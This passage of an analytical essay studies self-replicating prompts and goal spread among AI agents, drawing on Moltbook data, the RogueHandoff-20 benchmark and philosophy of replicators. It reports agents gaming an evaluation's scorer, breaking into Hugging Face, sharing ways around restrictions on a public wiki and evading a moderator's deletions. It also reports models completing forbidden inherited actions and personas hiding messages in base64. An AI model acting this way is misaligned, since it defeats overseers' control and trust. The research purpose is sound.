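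Li tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. An agent that follows its schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while one that a person prompts at will should post less regularly. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent that posts every four hours on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent looked autonomous, 54.8 percent looked human-influenced and 29.9 percent fell in between.

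Li also traced six phenomena that made Moltbook famous, including agents' claims to be conscious and the founding of a religion. None clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, one followed from the platform's design, and one was mixed.

Li checked the method using an outage of about 44 hours in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were behind the irregular accounts. However, an early return shows that the owner was paying attention, but not that the owner wrote the posts.

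The outage could also have distorted the scores. An agent with 20 gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score about 1.4, well inside the human range, unless the analysis left that gap out. Promotional wording and other signs of human prompting in the posts were not significantly related to timing. The 54.8 percent is therefore a more reliable measure of irregular posting than of human authorship. The evidence that people started the famous episodes is stronger, because it fits what Wiz and 404 Media found.

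Conversations on the site were also shallow, which would have made it hard for an idea to spread by persuasion. Li found that 93.8 percent of comments were direct replies to a post rather than part of a longer exchange. In threads that people had started, the original post's characteristics faded with a half-life of 0.58 replies, so only about 30 percent would remain after one reply. In *Mind Viruses*, by contrast, the seeds had up to ten turns with a single listener.

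### The search for a second hop

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for onward transmission in a collection of 1.4 million Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026. They first removed posts that mentioned one heavily spammed cryptocurrency token, which halved the collection. A keyword search for phrases about reposting, changing an agent's files or ignoring earlier instructions narrowed the rest to about 35,000 posts. The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify these, and it flagged about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors as attempts to spread something like a mind virus. To see whether others had copied the flagged posts, they searched for posts with the same links or unusual names, the same runs of ten words, or a similar meaning.

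Several groups of posts looked like outbreaks at first. The clearest was an invitation to post in a community called askmoltys. It included instructions for agents to copy the full invitation into their future posts and save that rule in memory, which makes it a self-replicating prompt. But seven accounts wrote most of the posts, at such similar intervals that one person probably ran them all. A few other agents followed the instructions, so the prompt spread one step beyond the seven accounts. When those accounts stopped, the others soon stopped too. If the invitation's reproduction number had been above one, it would have kept spreading without them.

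Crustafarianism, a crustacean-themed religion for agents, was a partial exception. Its posts included requests for agents to spread the message to other sites and an installation command that overwrote the agent's instruction file. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others kept posting briefly after it slowed down. But fewer than ten of the posts with the installation command came from other agents, and the installed files don't seem to have been designed to copy themselves. The religion was also popular with people online, some of whom may have signed up their own agents.

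Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that probably no mind virus spread successfully on Moltbook. But their search was rough. It would have missed a prompt that spread through subtle wording, and public posts can't show what agents saved in their files or sent in private messages. The result is good evidence against a large, open outbreak but weak evidence against a small or hidden one.

### Two message boards used by OpenAI's agents

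In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote it after six days at OpenAI. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 of them used the same unauthorised message board. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents developed a cheat for the whole evaluation within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats.

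*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the investigation's figures that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 per participant, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The other 500 or so used the board without joining in. It isn't clear from these totals alone whether those agents refused, were busy with something else or never read about the plan.

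The other board was DseWiki, a little-used German programming wiki that anyone could edit. According to tbreak, agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May 2026 and first succeeded on 24 May. They began by posting collections of links, and in June they started to address each other, pool answers and share ways around restrictions. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, there were about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They made backup copies with names that would come last in the alphabet, and one posted a notice telling readers where to look if its page disappeared.

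Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found about 18,000 posts under 3,700 self-chosen names. Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits. The number of names may not match the number of agents, since one agent could use several names and several agents could share one. The attribution to OpenAI is fairly secure. Many names referred to the company, and The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that server logs pointed to cloud computers of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses. Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents used a public wiki as a shared message board.

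The accounts of both incidents describe agents sharing answers and techniques. Such text spreads because readers find it useful, not because it contains an instruction to pass it on. The backup pages come closest to replication, since agents copied text so that other agents could still find it. But according to the accounts, the agents copied it in response to deletions, not because the text instructed them to.

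| Case | Attempt | Exposure | Adoption | Onward transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injections counted by Riegler and Gautam | 506 posts | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Zenity Labs' links | Researchers' own posts | At least the 1,000 or so endpoints that visited | The same endpoints followed a link | Not tested |
| The askmoltys invitation | Mostly seven coordinated accounts | Unknown | Some agents reposted it | No second hop found |
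| Crustafarianism | Mostly one agent | Unknown | Some agents joined in | Possible, but people may have carried it |
| Hugging Face message board | No outside attacker reported | About 1,200 agents used the board | About 700 joined the attack | Agents shared methods |
| DseWiki | No outside attacker reported | Posts under 3,700 names | Agents pooled answers and techniques | Agents shared methods and made backup copies |

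### Did the agents copy each other?

Hundreds of agents might do the same thing because they copied it from one another. They might also have arrived at it independently, since agents with the same weights and the same task tend to behave similarly. Or they might all have found it in the same source, such as the task materials or a public web page.

Some arithmetic shows how far separate invention could go. Suppose one agent in a thousand would think of the attack without help. Among 1,200 agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 70 percent:

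1 − (1 − 0.001)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

However, the expected number is only 1.2 agents. For 700 to join without any copying, about 58 percent would have to come up with the idea independently. If the model's tendency were that strong, its agents should often come up with the idea when they run without a message board, but checking this would require controlled runs of the same task. Independent invention could easily explain the first attacker, but it explains the other 699 only if agents running that model were very likely to come up with the idea. This is possible, because Wu and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that used misaligned strategies on difficult tasks.

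Agents clearly communicated, since their joint work over several days is hard to explain otherwise. It is still unclear whether an agent joined the attack because of what it read. An agent that had already decided to cheat could have gone to the board for help. The agents also shared the aim of doing well on the evaluation from the start, so another agent only had to supply a method.

It is also unclear how the agents found the same board. Wu and colleagues suggest that they may have had another, unrecognised channel, but also list common task inputs, independent discovery and information already on the public web. They accept that the agents' convergence on one board isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. On DseWiki, the early collections of links could have come from agents that each found an editable page, while the later messages to other agents are evidence of communication.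 The notice about the backup pages shows that an agent was trying to reach others, but not that any of them followed it.

### An epidemic explanation

Wu and colleagues at Tencent Zhuque Lab, a security laboratory in China, propose that such incidents develop like epidemics. First, an agent hits on an unsafe strategy during ordinary work, which they call accidental mutation. ("Mutation" usually means a change in what is copied, but here it means a change in one agent's behaviour while its weights stay fixed.) Contagion follows if other agents receive and adopt the strategy. Recovery occurs when an agent abandons the strategy, or when someone isolates or resets the agent.

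The mathematics separates how often outbreaks start from how far they spread. If the chance of a spontaneous deviation is *p* at each decision, then over *M* independent decisions the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ, as in the calculation above. For a population of similar agents, the reproduction number is:

R₀ = d × q

Here *d* is the average number of other agents that an infected agent passes its unsafe work to before it recovers, and *q* is the chance that a recipient adopts it. Since *p* does not appear in this equation, training agents to deviate less often would make outbreaks rarer but not smaller. Reducing their size requires fewer contacts, more resistant recipients or faster recovery.

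Wu and colleagues tested two parts of this account separately. To see whether supposedly separate agents could communicate, they examined 14 public set-ups for running agent evaluations. In one widely used coding harness, they passed three fresh pieces of text between two environments over a shared default network. In another, separate networks blocked the same kind of transfer. The researchers supplied the address themselves and used no language model, so the test showed that a path existed but did not show whether an agent would find or use it.

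### What agents do with inherited work

The other test, *RogueHandoff-20*, measures whether agents continue unsafe work they did not start. Its 20 scenarios cover areas such as finance, medical communication and software releases. In each, the agent has two tools for inspecting a proposed action and the rule against it, a third that carries out the forbidden action, and a fourth that resolves the matter safely.

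Each model faced every scenario as a legitimate task, as a direct request for the harmful action, and as work inherited from another agent. For the inherited version, the researchers gave the harmful request to a Qwen model modified to refuse less. It inspected the situation and chose the forbidden action, and the researchers froze the record just before that action took effect. The model under test received this record as its own preceding work, with only the instruction to continue. A protected log showed whether it carried out the action. The last two models in the table received the pending action as ordinary text because their providers did not accept the original format.

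| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| glm-5.3-flash-ioa | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| glm-5.3-ioa | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-flash-ioa (as text) | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, through a third party (as text) | 0% | 21% | 53% |

For the first four models, the rate of harmful behavior rose from 0 to 5 percent on normal tasks to between 40 and 95 percent after inherited work. This comparison exaggerates the effect of inherited work, because the inherited record also contained a harmful request. Compared with direct requests, which are a fairer baseline, inherited work added 5 to 45 percentage points. Qwen's increase was one scenario out of 20, but DeepSeek's model did the harmful thing in nine more scenarios, and no scenario changed in the other direction.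 A model that refuses a harmful request may therefore still carry it out if it appears to have already begun the job.

Most of the effect seems to depend on the pending action. When the researchers cut the record short, DeepSeek's model did no harm, even when they kept three quarters of the text. But it never completed the task safely in those runs, and it timed out in 22 of 60, so the absence of harm does not mean that it recovered. The smaller GLM model did harm in six of the 22 shortened runs that included a complete tool call, and in none of the 38 that stopped partway through reasoning or ordinary text.

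*RogueHandoff-20* is a poor match for a message board because it puts a half-finished action in the agent's own history, whereas an agent on a board reads advice from a stranger, which it can ignore. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real messages may differ in authority, format and content. The closest real counterpart is probably an agent that takes over another's task or resumes its own after an interruption.

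*RogueHandoff-20* also states that it did not reconstruct the OpenAI incidents or observe an outbreak. It covers a single handoff and does not measure whether the recipient would pass the unsafe work on, so researchers can't use its results directly as *q* in the equation. To estimate outbreak risk, they would need to measure spontaneous deviations, contacts, onward adoption and recovery in the same system.

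The low rate of harm on normal tasks is uncertain too, because each model ran each scenario only once. Wu and colleagues calculate that even zero harmful results in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 13.9 percent. At that rate, about 167 of 1,200 agents would deviate without contact with another agent. The test shows that agents can be much more willing to continue unsafe work than to start it, but it doesn't show that spontaneous deviations are rare enough for contagion to be the main cause of a large incident.

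## Does a spreading instruction count as goal replication?

Only some spreading instructions replicate a goal. When Morris II passes from one email assistant to the next, its text survives, but neither assistant starts pursuing a new goal. When one coding agent persuades another to care about whales, and the second sets up a whale project, what has spread looks more like a goal. Biologists' definition of a replicator and philosophers' accounts of what it means to have a goal help distinguish these cases.

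### What a replicator is

The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced replicators in 1976 as a more general term than genes, and later defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), he gave replicators three properties: longevity (how long a pattern lasts through its copies), fecundity (how many copies it produces) and copy-fidelity (how closely the copies match). A chain letter can have all three. Each sheet is soon thrown away, but the wording may circulate for decades if enough people copy it out accurately.

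A replicator can rely on something else to copy it. A strand of DNA does nothing on its own, and a page in a photocopier contributes only the marks on it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith classifies things that reproduce partly by whose machinery they use. A bacterium is a "simple" reproducer because it divides using its own machinery. An animal is "collective" because it consists of cells that can themselves reproduce, and a virus is "scaffolded" because a cell has to copy it. A self-replicating prompt is scaffolded too, since it needs someone else's model to read it and someone else's email account or chat channel to send it.

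Dawkins called the bodies that genes build "vehicles". The philosopher David Hull thought this made them sound too passive and proposed "interactor" instead. An interactor deals with its surroundings as a unit, and its success or failure affects how many copies each replicator leaves. For a spreading prompt, the text is the replicator and the infected agent is the interactor. In the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that kept the text outside their instruction file mostly never brought it up, so the replicator was intact but the interactor usually did nothing to spread it.

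Kim Sterelny and two colleagues add that copies must lead to further copies, through a process whose function is to preserve what the copied thing does. An email that makes ten assistants leak a file has no line of descent if none of them passes the email on.

A pattern can meet all these requirements without anyone pursuing a goal, as the chain letter shows. Replicator theory can therefore explain how a prompt spreads, but it can't settle whether a goal has spread with it.

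### What it takes for an agent to have a goal

A chess program's next move is hard to predict from its code, but easier to predict if you assume it is trying to win. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. You treat a system as if it had beliefs and desires, work out what it would sensibly do, and check whether it does. If this predicts its behaviour well, you are justified in saying it has the goal you assumed, whether or not it is conscious or feels any desire.

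The stance can make goals look more common than they are. Saying that a thermostat "turns on the heating below 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour just as well as saying that it wants the room to be 20 degrees. A useful standard is whether attributing a goal predicts behaviour that a simpler description misses.

Suppose an office agent receives a message that urges it to save paper and gives one example, printing on both sides. The agent will print on both sides whether it merely follows the text or has the goal of saving paper. But if it has the goal, it may also suggest emailing the programme instead of printing it when someone asks it to organise a conference. The best evidence of a goal is therefore how the agent behaves in situations the text does not cover.

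*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* applies Godfrey-Smith's category to goals. It describes a scaffolded agent as something that can achieve its goals only through "agentic machinery" that is not its own. The counterpart is an agent with a "goal-shaped hole", which has the machinery but lacks a goal. The easiest agents to infect in *Mind Viruses* fit that second description well, since they had no defined identity and no task.

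One difficulty is that a person with a hammer also relies on outside equipment. The essay argues that people can find and use many tools for many purposes, while a scaffolded agent needs one particular kind of thing to complete it. It also suggests "optimizer" as a less committal word than "agent". For a spreading prompt, it is simpler to say that the text describes a goal, and the host has that goal once its behaviour shows it.

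### A test with five conditions

The following test is a new construction from these ideas. It is not an established standard, and someone who read Dawkins or Dennett differently could draw the line elsewhere. A goal has replicated if:

1. The new agent acts towards the same end as the agent that passed it on.
2. It has that end because of the transmission.
3. It pursues the end by means that the text did not spell out.
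4. The end outlasts the session in which the agent acquired it.
5. The agent can pass the end on.

Whether two agents have the same goal depends on how finely we describe it. Suppose one agent argues for legal rights for AI and, several hops later, another urges everyone to treat other minds with respect. They share a goal if we call it "concern for other minds" but not if we call it "legal rights for AI". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for replicators in general. No two things are identical if described finely enough, and without a principled choice of description, the claim that replication is fundamental becomes arbitrary. Anyone who runs the test should write down a description of the goal beforehand and stick to it.

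The requirement that transmission caused the end rules out agents that would have pursued it anyway, such as the OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face attack, which already wanted to do well on their evaluation. To measure the effect of transmission, researchers need a comparison group of agents that never received the message. If *p₀* is the share of those agents that take up the end and *p₁* is the share among agents that did receive it, the message accounts for this fraction of the adopters in the second group:

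(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

For example, if 10 percent of idle agents take up AI rights without receiving a message and 40 percent do after receiving one, the message accounts for three quarters of the adopters that received it, because (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. This assumes the message never deters an agent that would otherwise have taken up the cause.

The condition about means distinguishes having a goal from following an order. It is the hardest one for most worms to meet, because the people who write them usually spell out exactly what the host should do.

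Requiring an aim to outlast the session is stricter than replicator theory needs, since a prompt could survive for years by reaching a new agent just before each old session ended. But if an agent drops an aim as soon as a conversation finishes, it is hard to tell whether the aim was a goal or just the current task. Rejecting this requirement would not change any of the conclusions below.

The last condition requires only that the agent can pass the goal on, because a converted agent may have the goal without ever meeting another agent. However, the evidence is much stronger if researchers see it convert another agent.

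### Applying the test

| Case | Same end? | Because of the transmission? | Its own means? | Outlasts the session? | Can pass it on? | Goal replication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text echoed in an email | No | Yes, but only text arrives | No | Only the text does | Only the text | No |
| Action carried out on instruction | In part | Yes | Rarely | Yes, if the agent saves it | Yes | Borderline |
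| Adopted ideology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Sometimes | Probably |
| Ideology that fades while the spread continues | Not after several hops | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, in altered form | Yes, in altered form | Not of the original goal |
| Unstated bias | No end | Yes | No | Not tested | Weakly | No |
| Agent that installs its own prompt and harness on another model's weights | Yes, if the new model follows the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under that condition |
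| Persona that spreads through human users | Possibly | Often unclear | Yes | Yes, with saved text or memory | Yes, with human help | Unproven |

Text that a model merely echoes is the clearest case of a spreading instruction that doesn't count as goal replication. An email assistant infected with Morris II still drafts replies for its user, and once we know the prompt, knowing what the attacker wants doesn't help us predict the assistant's behaviour. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention a purer example from earlier research, in which strings of characters force a model to repeat them as soon as they enter its context. These strings spread effectively but leave the model unable to work as an agent, so it can't pursue any goal.

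Actions carried out on instruction are harder to classify. AgentWorm's hosts ran commands that the worm supplied, which shows obedience. But a host that talks to a stranger may have to choose its own words, as when the pirate agent in *Mind Viruses* saved the instructions in dialect. The host is then choosing some of the means of spreading the text, even if it runs the payload mechanically. The agents in Peigné and colleagues' chemistry laboratory also worked out how to follow the dangerous order, but the order did not persist beyond that task.

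Among the experiments on spreading messages, the adopted ideologies come closest to goal replication. In the coding team, one Claude Haiku 4.5 agent that took up AI welfare told another that it had added a feature to log when agents' sessions ended. It said this would not save them but would "mark that they existed". The agent had chosen a practical step within its own project that served the cause. In the whale experiment, the infected agent helped plan a map of underwater listening stations, but the original host supplied that task, so it is weaker evidence that the converts chose how to serve the cause themselves.

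Neither of the *Mind Viruses* experiments clearly shows all five conditions in the same agents. The coding team never started a second session, and the chain experiment measured ideology mostly through answers to questions rather than projects.

The goal of spreading a message may still replicate after the ideology behind it fades. An agent that no longer mentions AI rights may still try to persuade every agent it meets to save and repeat a message. If it finds its own arguments for doing so, it has the goal of spreading the message.

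The unstated bias in *Thought Virus* does not count as a goal, because an agent that names lions more often is not doing anything for lions. If the agent also started steering its user's holiday plans towards safari parks, there would be a case for calling the bias a goal.

An agent that installs its own prompt and harness on another model's weights most easily counts as goal replication, because the copy starts with the same standing goals and the tools to pursue them. Godfrey-Smith's *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* offers a biological counterpart in the lichen, a partnership between a fungus and algae. Some lichen fungi release spores that travel alone and form a new lichen only if they meet suitable algae. Similarly, a prompt and harness can travel alone but need a model at the destination. A different model may interpret the same prompt differently, so the condition to check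 most carefully is whether the copy has the same goals.

### Personas that people carry

In 2025 some chatbot users began posting messages on behalf of AI characters that claimed to have "awakened". *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, that appeared to do this. Lopez calls the characters "Spiral Personas" because they talked so much about spirals as a symbol of consciousness and growth. The cases were rare early in the year and multiplied around the start of April. Most began with ChatGPT 4o, though many personas later moved to other models, often at the AI's suggestion.

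People copied two kinds of text for these personas. A "seed" is a prompt designed to bring out another persona of the same general type. Lopez tried a few on ChatGPT 5, and about half produced something similar. A "spore" is a saved description of one particular persona, which lets it continue in another chat or on another model.

CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that the personas began organising a project in about 30 percent of cases. Users founded online communities, campaigned for AI rights and published manifestos, some of them meant to influence the training of future models. Some also pasted replies from their own AI into other people's threads so that the two personas could talk. One user joked that they were "copy and paste bots". In one exchange that Lopez decoded, the personas switched to base64, which encodes text as letters and numbers, so the people carrying the messages probably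 couldn't read them.

Since a persona can move between models, Lopez concludes that the persona is the agent and the model is more like the material it runs on. *Persona Parasitology* instead identifies the replicator as a pattern of information that can exist in both people and models, and treats the persona as a symptom. Hull's distinction is compatible with both views. People copy the pattern, while the persona and its user together act in the world and get the pattern copied.

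It is less clear that transmission gave the personas their goals. Lopez notes that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find "their" insights elsewhere and thought someone had stolen them. ChatGPT 4o could also produce such a persona without any seed. A reader commenting on *Persona Parasitology* suggests that a model tuned to keep people engaged could learn to use vague spiritual talk because it works on some of them. Thousands of users could then have similar experiences because they used the same product, just as people who eat at the same restaurant can all fall ill without infecting one another. The best evidence of replication would come from personas that began with someone else's seed on a model that rarely produces them without one.

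Readers of Lopez's post also argued over whether "parasite" was a fair word. One objected that people may spread these texts because they believe a sentient being needs their help, which would make them misguided altruists instead of infected hosts. They compared the parasite account to a description of Christianity that never mentions what Christians believe. Another replied that a meme can spread in the same way whether or not its claims are true. Lopez answered that an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel happy too, so willing carriers do not rule out parasitism.

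The first reader's point still matters for prediction, because we can't tell which texts people will copy without knowing why they copy them. It also suggests that the goal may have replicated more clearly in some users than in the next chatbot. A user who takes up AI rights after talking to a persona, founds a community for the cause, works on it for months and recruits others meets nearly all the conditions. The doubtful condition is again whether the persona caused the user to adopt the goal, because Lopez says AI rights typically fit with something the user already valued.

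Lopez selected and read the cases by hand, so they show a recurring pattern but not how common it is or how often one persona led to another.

### Whose goal is it?

An attacker often writes the prompt to get something, but it doesn't follow that the goal belongs only to the attacker, or that the agent is just a tool with no stake in the outcome. A volunteer can work sincerely for a charity whose founder only wanted the donations. Wu and colleagues make a related distinction between originating an unsafe strategy and adopting it, and an agent that adopts one can still act on it and pass it on.

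The attacker's goal can also differ from the host's. Papadopoulos and colleagues spread a belief in national supremacy to study it, and they told the seed-writing model only to create a belief that would spread. An infected agent wrote in its memory that an "Iron Foundation" of German-style order was the only reality, though neither the researchers nor the seed-writing model needed to have German dominance as a goal. An attacker's private aim, such as making money, usually does not replicate. The goal described in the text might, and it could continue to direct agents after the attacker had lost interest.

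Another objection is that the agent only follows instructions. Developers train models to follow instructions in their context, including a spreading prompt, and an agent can carry out an order without sharing its purpose. This objection holds for a worm that lists exact commands, but it is less convincing when the prompt gives an open-ended cause such as AI welfare, because an agent can't advance that cause in a coding project without working out what would help.

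A stronger version of the objection is that the agent may have one lasting goal, to follow whatever instructions are in its context, and the new cause is just the latest of these. *Mind Viruses* provides some evidence for this. Agents that had received a warning often persuaded infected ones to clean their own files, so at least some hosts did not hold their new goals very firmly.

Even if the agent's commitment to the goal is shallow, the goal still predicts what the agent will do while the text remains in its context. An agent includes its stored text as well as its model, so the goal can belong to the agent without belonging to the model's weights, and deleting that text would change the agent. A goal of the agent as currently set up has replicated, but saying that the underlying model had acquired it would be misleading.

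### Does anything new exist, and does it last?

Replication normally produces something new, but a prompt infection doesn't start a new model and doesn't have to start a new agent. If the model was already running, perhaps the infection has only changed an existing system and nothing has reproduced.

*Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) starts by defining reproduction as the production of a new individual, mainly caused by one or more earlier individuals of the same kind. This excludes growth and things that appear without definite parents. By this definition, an infected agent is not the offspring of the agent that infected it. But a spreading prompt makes new copies of its text inside existing agents, just as a virus makes new viruses inside existing cells.

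The philosopher James Griesemer holds the stricter view that a parent must pass material parts to its offspring. Godfrey-Smith considers this too narrow because viruses can reproduce by serving as templates, without contributing material. *Persona Parasitology* offers a closer analogy in prions, which are misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in the same way. A prion gives an existing protein a new shape, much as a spreading instruction gives an existing agent a new goal.

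Biologists also disagree about when a copy is a new individual. A grove of quaking aspens can look like thousands of trees but share one root system. Every Red Delicious apple tree descends from cuttings of a single tree in Iowa, and the biologist Daniel Janzen argued that a scattered population of genetically identical dandelions is one large plant without a trunk. Similarly, a hundred instances started from one instruction file could count as a hundred agents or as one agent that has grown. Godfrey-Smith favours a permissive view in which reproduction comes in degrees, so the choice should depend on the question. Counting running instances makes sense for estimating damage, but counting separate transmissions is more useful for tracing where a goal came from.

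The objection is still right about scale. A prompt that only changes existing agents can't infect more of them than people have set up, whereas an agent that starts new instances can increase the population.

Dawkins's requirement that a replicator be long-lived applies to the information in a line of copies, not to each individual copy. A gene loses half its physical substance each time it replicates, but its information lasts. The related argument that a goal can't be a replicator if it exists only in a context, because the context may disappear within hours, is therefore mistaken.

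A goal that spreads among an agent's temporary helpers and disappears when the task ends has replicated, but its line of descent is short. The immune system works similarly. Immune cells that respond to an infection mutate rapidly, and those that fit the invader best multiply. This has all the features of selection within one body, but what the cells have gained is lost when the person dies. Saving a goal to a file or passing it to another agent gives its line a chance to continue.

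The argument from longevity therefore excludes only a goal that never leaves its first session, and that goal already fails the test.

### Are goals copied or rebuilt?

The anthropologist Dan Sperber made the most serious objection to the idea that culture consists of replicators. He argued that for one thing to be a copy of another, the information that makes them alike must come from the original. When one person's laughter sets off another's, the second laugh resembles the first but isn't a copy, because the listener already knew how to laugh and only needed a trigger. If people rebuild most ideas from hints in this way, the ideas stay similar because human minds are similar, with little real copying.

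Research on culture has moved partly in this direction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have largely abandoned memetics, the study of cultural replicators, though other evolutionary approaches absorbed some of its insights. The anthropologist Scott Atran, for example, described memes as "attractor points" that culture tends towards, rather than as replicators.

The difficulty is greater for AI agents because many share identical weights, and two instances of one model are likely to fill a gap in a message in the same way. The seeds in *Mind Viruses* sounded alike whatever they promoted. The Spiral Personas also converged on their themes largely without copying one another. In both cases, much of the resemblance probably came from the models.

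Arbitrary details help distinguish copying from rebuilding. An agent might start talking about consciousness by itself, but it is unlikely to start praising the number 613 or planning whale research in the middle of a coding task. If it does so after hearing from another agent, that detail almost certainly came from the message. Researchers who want to show replication should therefore use goals that the model rarely produces by itself. For the same reason, whale welfare is better evidence than AI welfare, which many of these models seem ready to discuss anyway.

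Exact copying avoids the difficulty for text, because a host that saves a passage word for word plainly got the information from that passage. But an exact copy is weak evidence that the host has adopted the goal, since a host can store words perfectly without acting on them.

Sperber's argument also helps explain why goal replication needs both copying and rebuilding. The receiving agent has to get the goal from the sender, because otherwise transmission didn't cause it, but it also has to work out at least some of the means itself, because otherwise it is only following a script. The paper-saving agent took its goal from a message and worked out the emailed programme by itself.

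The source of the resemblance between agents matters because separating them should slow an idea that passes from host to host, but will do nothing if every instance produces the idea independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection to the "reconstitutor", which the philosophers Veigl, Suárez and Stencel proposed in 2022 as a structure that each generation produces again, whatever the cause. It objects that without the causal links between generations, it would be hard to predict how the population will evolve.

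### What to remove, and what selection would favour

If only the text replicates, defenders need to search mailboxes and files for it, delete it and check that no copy remains. If a goal has replicated, deleting the original message may not be enough. The agent may have described the goal in its own words, started a project to advance it or set up a script to keep it going, and any of these could bring the goal back in a later session. Defenders would need to restore the agent's files to an earlier state and then test the agent in situations where the goal would change its behavior.

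If the agent has copied its prompt and harness elsewhere, cleaning the original machine leaves the copy running, so defenders would have to find and stop it too. They would not have to retrain the weights to remove the infection in any of these cases, although training could make agents harder to reinfect.

Human carriers also make cleanup harder. OpenAI retired ChatGPT 4o on 7 August 2025, and Lopez saw the phenomenon decline that month. OpenAI brought the model back within days after users campaigned for it. Lopez still found new cases after the retirement, and expects the personas to survive on openly available models through saved seeds and spores. The decline suggests that one model was responsible for much of the phenomenon, but other things may have changed too. Removing a model can reduce the number of new personas without removing the text people have saved or their wish to use it.

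The answer also affects what selection would favour, if it acted on these prompts at all. If the text is the replicator, selection favours whatever wording gets agents to pass it on, and a payload that hinders spreading will tend to disappear. If the goal is the replicator, selection favours goals that agents readily adopt, keep and persuade others to share, and such a goal could survive many changes of wording. In both cases, selection favours what the attacker wanted only if it also helps the prompt or the goal to spread.

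A host's good intentions would not make the pattern safe either. *Persona Parasitology* argues that a persona may sincerely want peaceful coexistence while belonging to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. Selection could favour sincere personas, because people are more willing to help them.

The same essay predicts that how much harm a pattern does will depend on how it travels. A persona that relies on a long relationship with one user needs that person to stay well enough to keep talking. A persona that only needs its user to post a manifesto can do more damage and still spread. If the pattern travels directly between AI agents, harming people no longer slows its spread, so selection would not limit that harm. The prediction is based on an analogy with biological parasites. It is uncertain how well the analogy applies to text, because agents can deliberately redesign a message,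 whereas parasites cannot redesign themselves.

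## Could natural selection act on spreading prompts?

Natural selection could act on spreading prompts, and in one small experiment it apparently did. It requires only that copies differ in ways that affect how often they spread, and that they pass those differences on. The copies don't have to be alive, and nobody has to direct the process. It is far less certain that prompts would evolve much outside a laboratory, because known outbreaks have been short and defenders can change the hosts quickly.

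### Lewontin's three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. **Variation:** the members of a population differ.
2. **Differences in reproduction:** some kinds survive and reproduce more than others in a given environment.
3. **Heredity:** parents that reproduce well tend to have offspring that reproduce well.

Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The summary does not specify how inheritance works, so habits that one generation learns from another count as well as genes. The members of the population also don't have to compete for anything scarce. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, it becomes a larger share of the total, although neither takes food from the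 other. In the same way, one prompt could become more common relative to another even if the two never reached the same agent.

Spreading prompts vary. In the chain experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents retold messages in their own words and merged them with their standard instructions. Seeds that asked for exact copying varied much less. AgentWorm varies even less when it travels as a link, because every host loads the same web page.

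Prompts also differ in how well they reproduce. Hosts that kept an action seed in their instruction file infected far more agents than hosts that kept it elsewhere, but this difference matters for selection only if new hosts inherit it. A prompt can pass on the advantage if its text includes an instruction about where to save it. If each agent chose the location regardless of what the previous host had done, the advantage would disappear at the next hop.

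Heredity is the hardest condition to meet, and it conflicts with variation. If agents copy a prompt exactly, they pass on every advantage but create no new ones. Free paraphrasing creates many new versions but may lose whatever made the old one work. Adaptation needs mostly accurate copying with occasional changes.

### Breeding is not natural selection

The evolutionary search in *Mind Viruses* meets all three conditions, but the researchers did the selecting. In the chain version, they kept the three best of nine seeds in each generation, and a language model wrote three variations on each. A seed scored points when agents tried to spread it, when new agents saved it, and when those agents carried out the intended action or expressed the intended ideology. So a seed that spread well but lost its content scored lower.

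Nobody keeps such a score when prompts spread by themselves. Variation also arises differently. The language model read transcripts of the best attempts and revised each seed to fix its weaknesses, whereas an ordinary host may change a prompt for style or to save space. The search is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. It shows that effective prompts exist and can be found, but not that a population of agents would produce them unaided.

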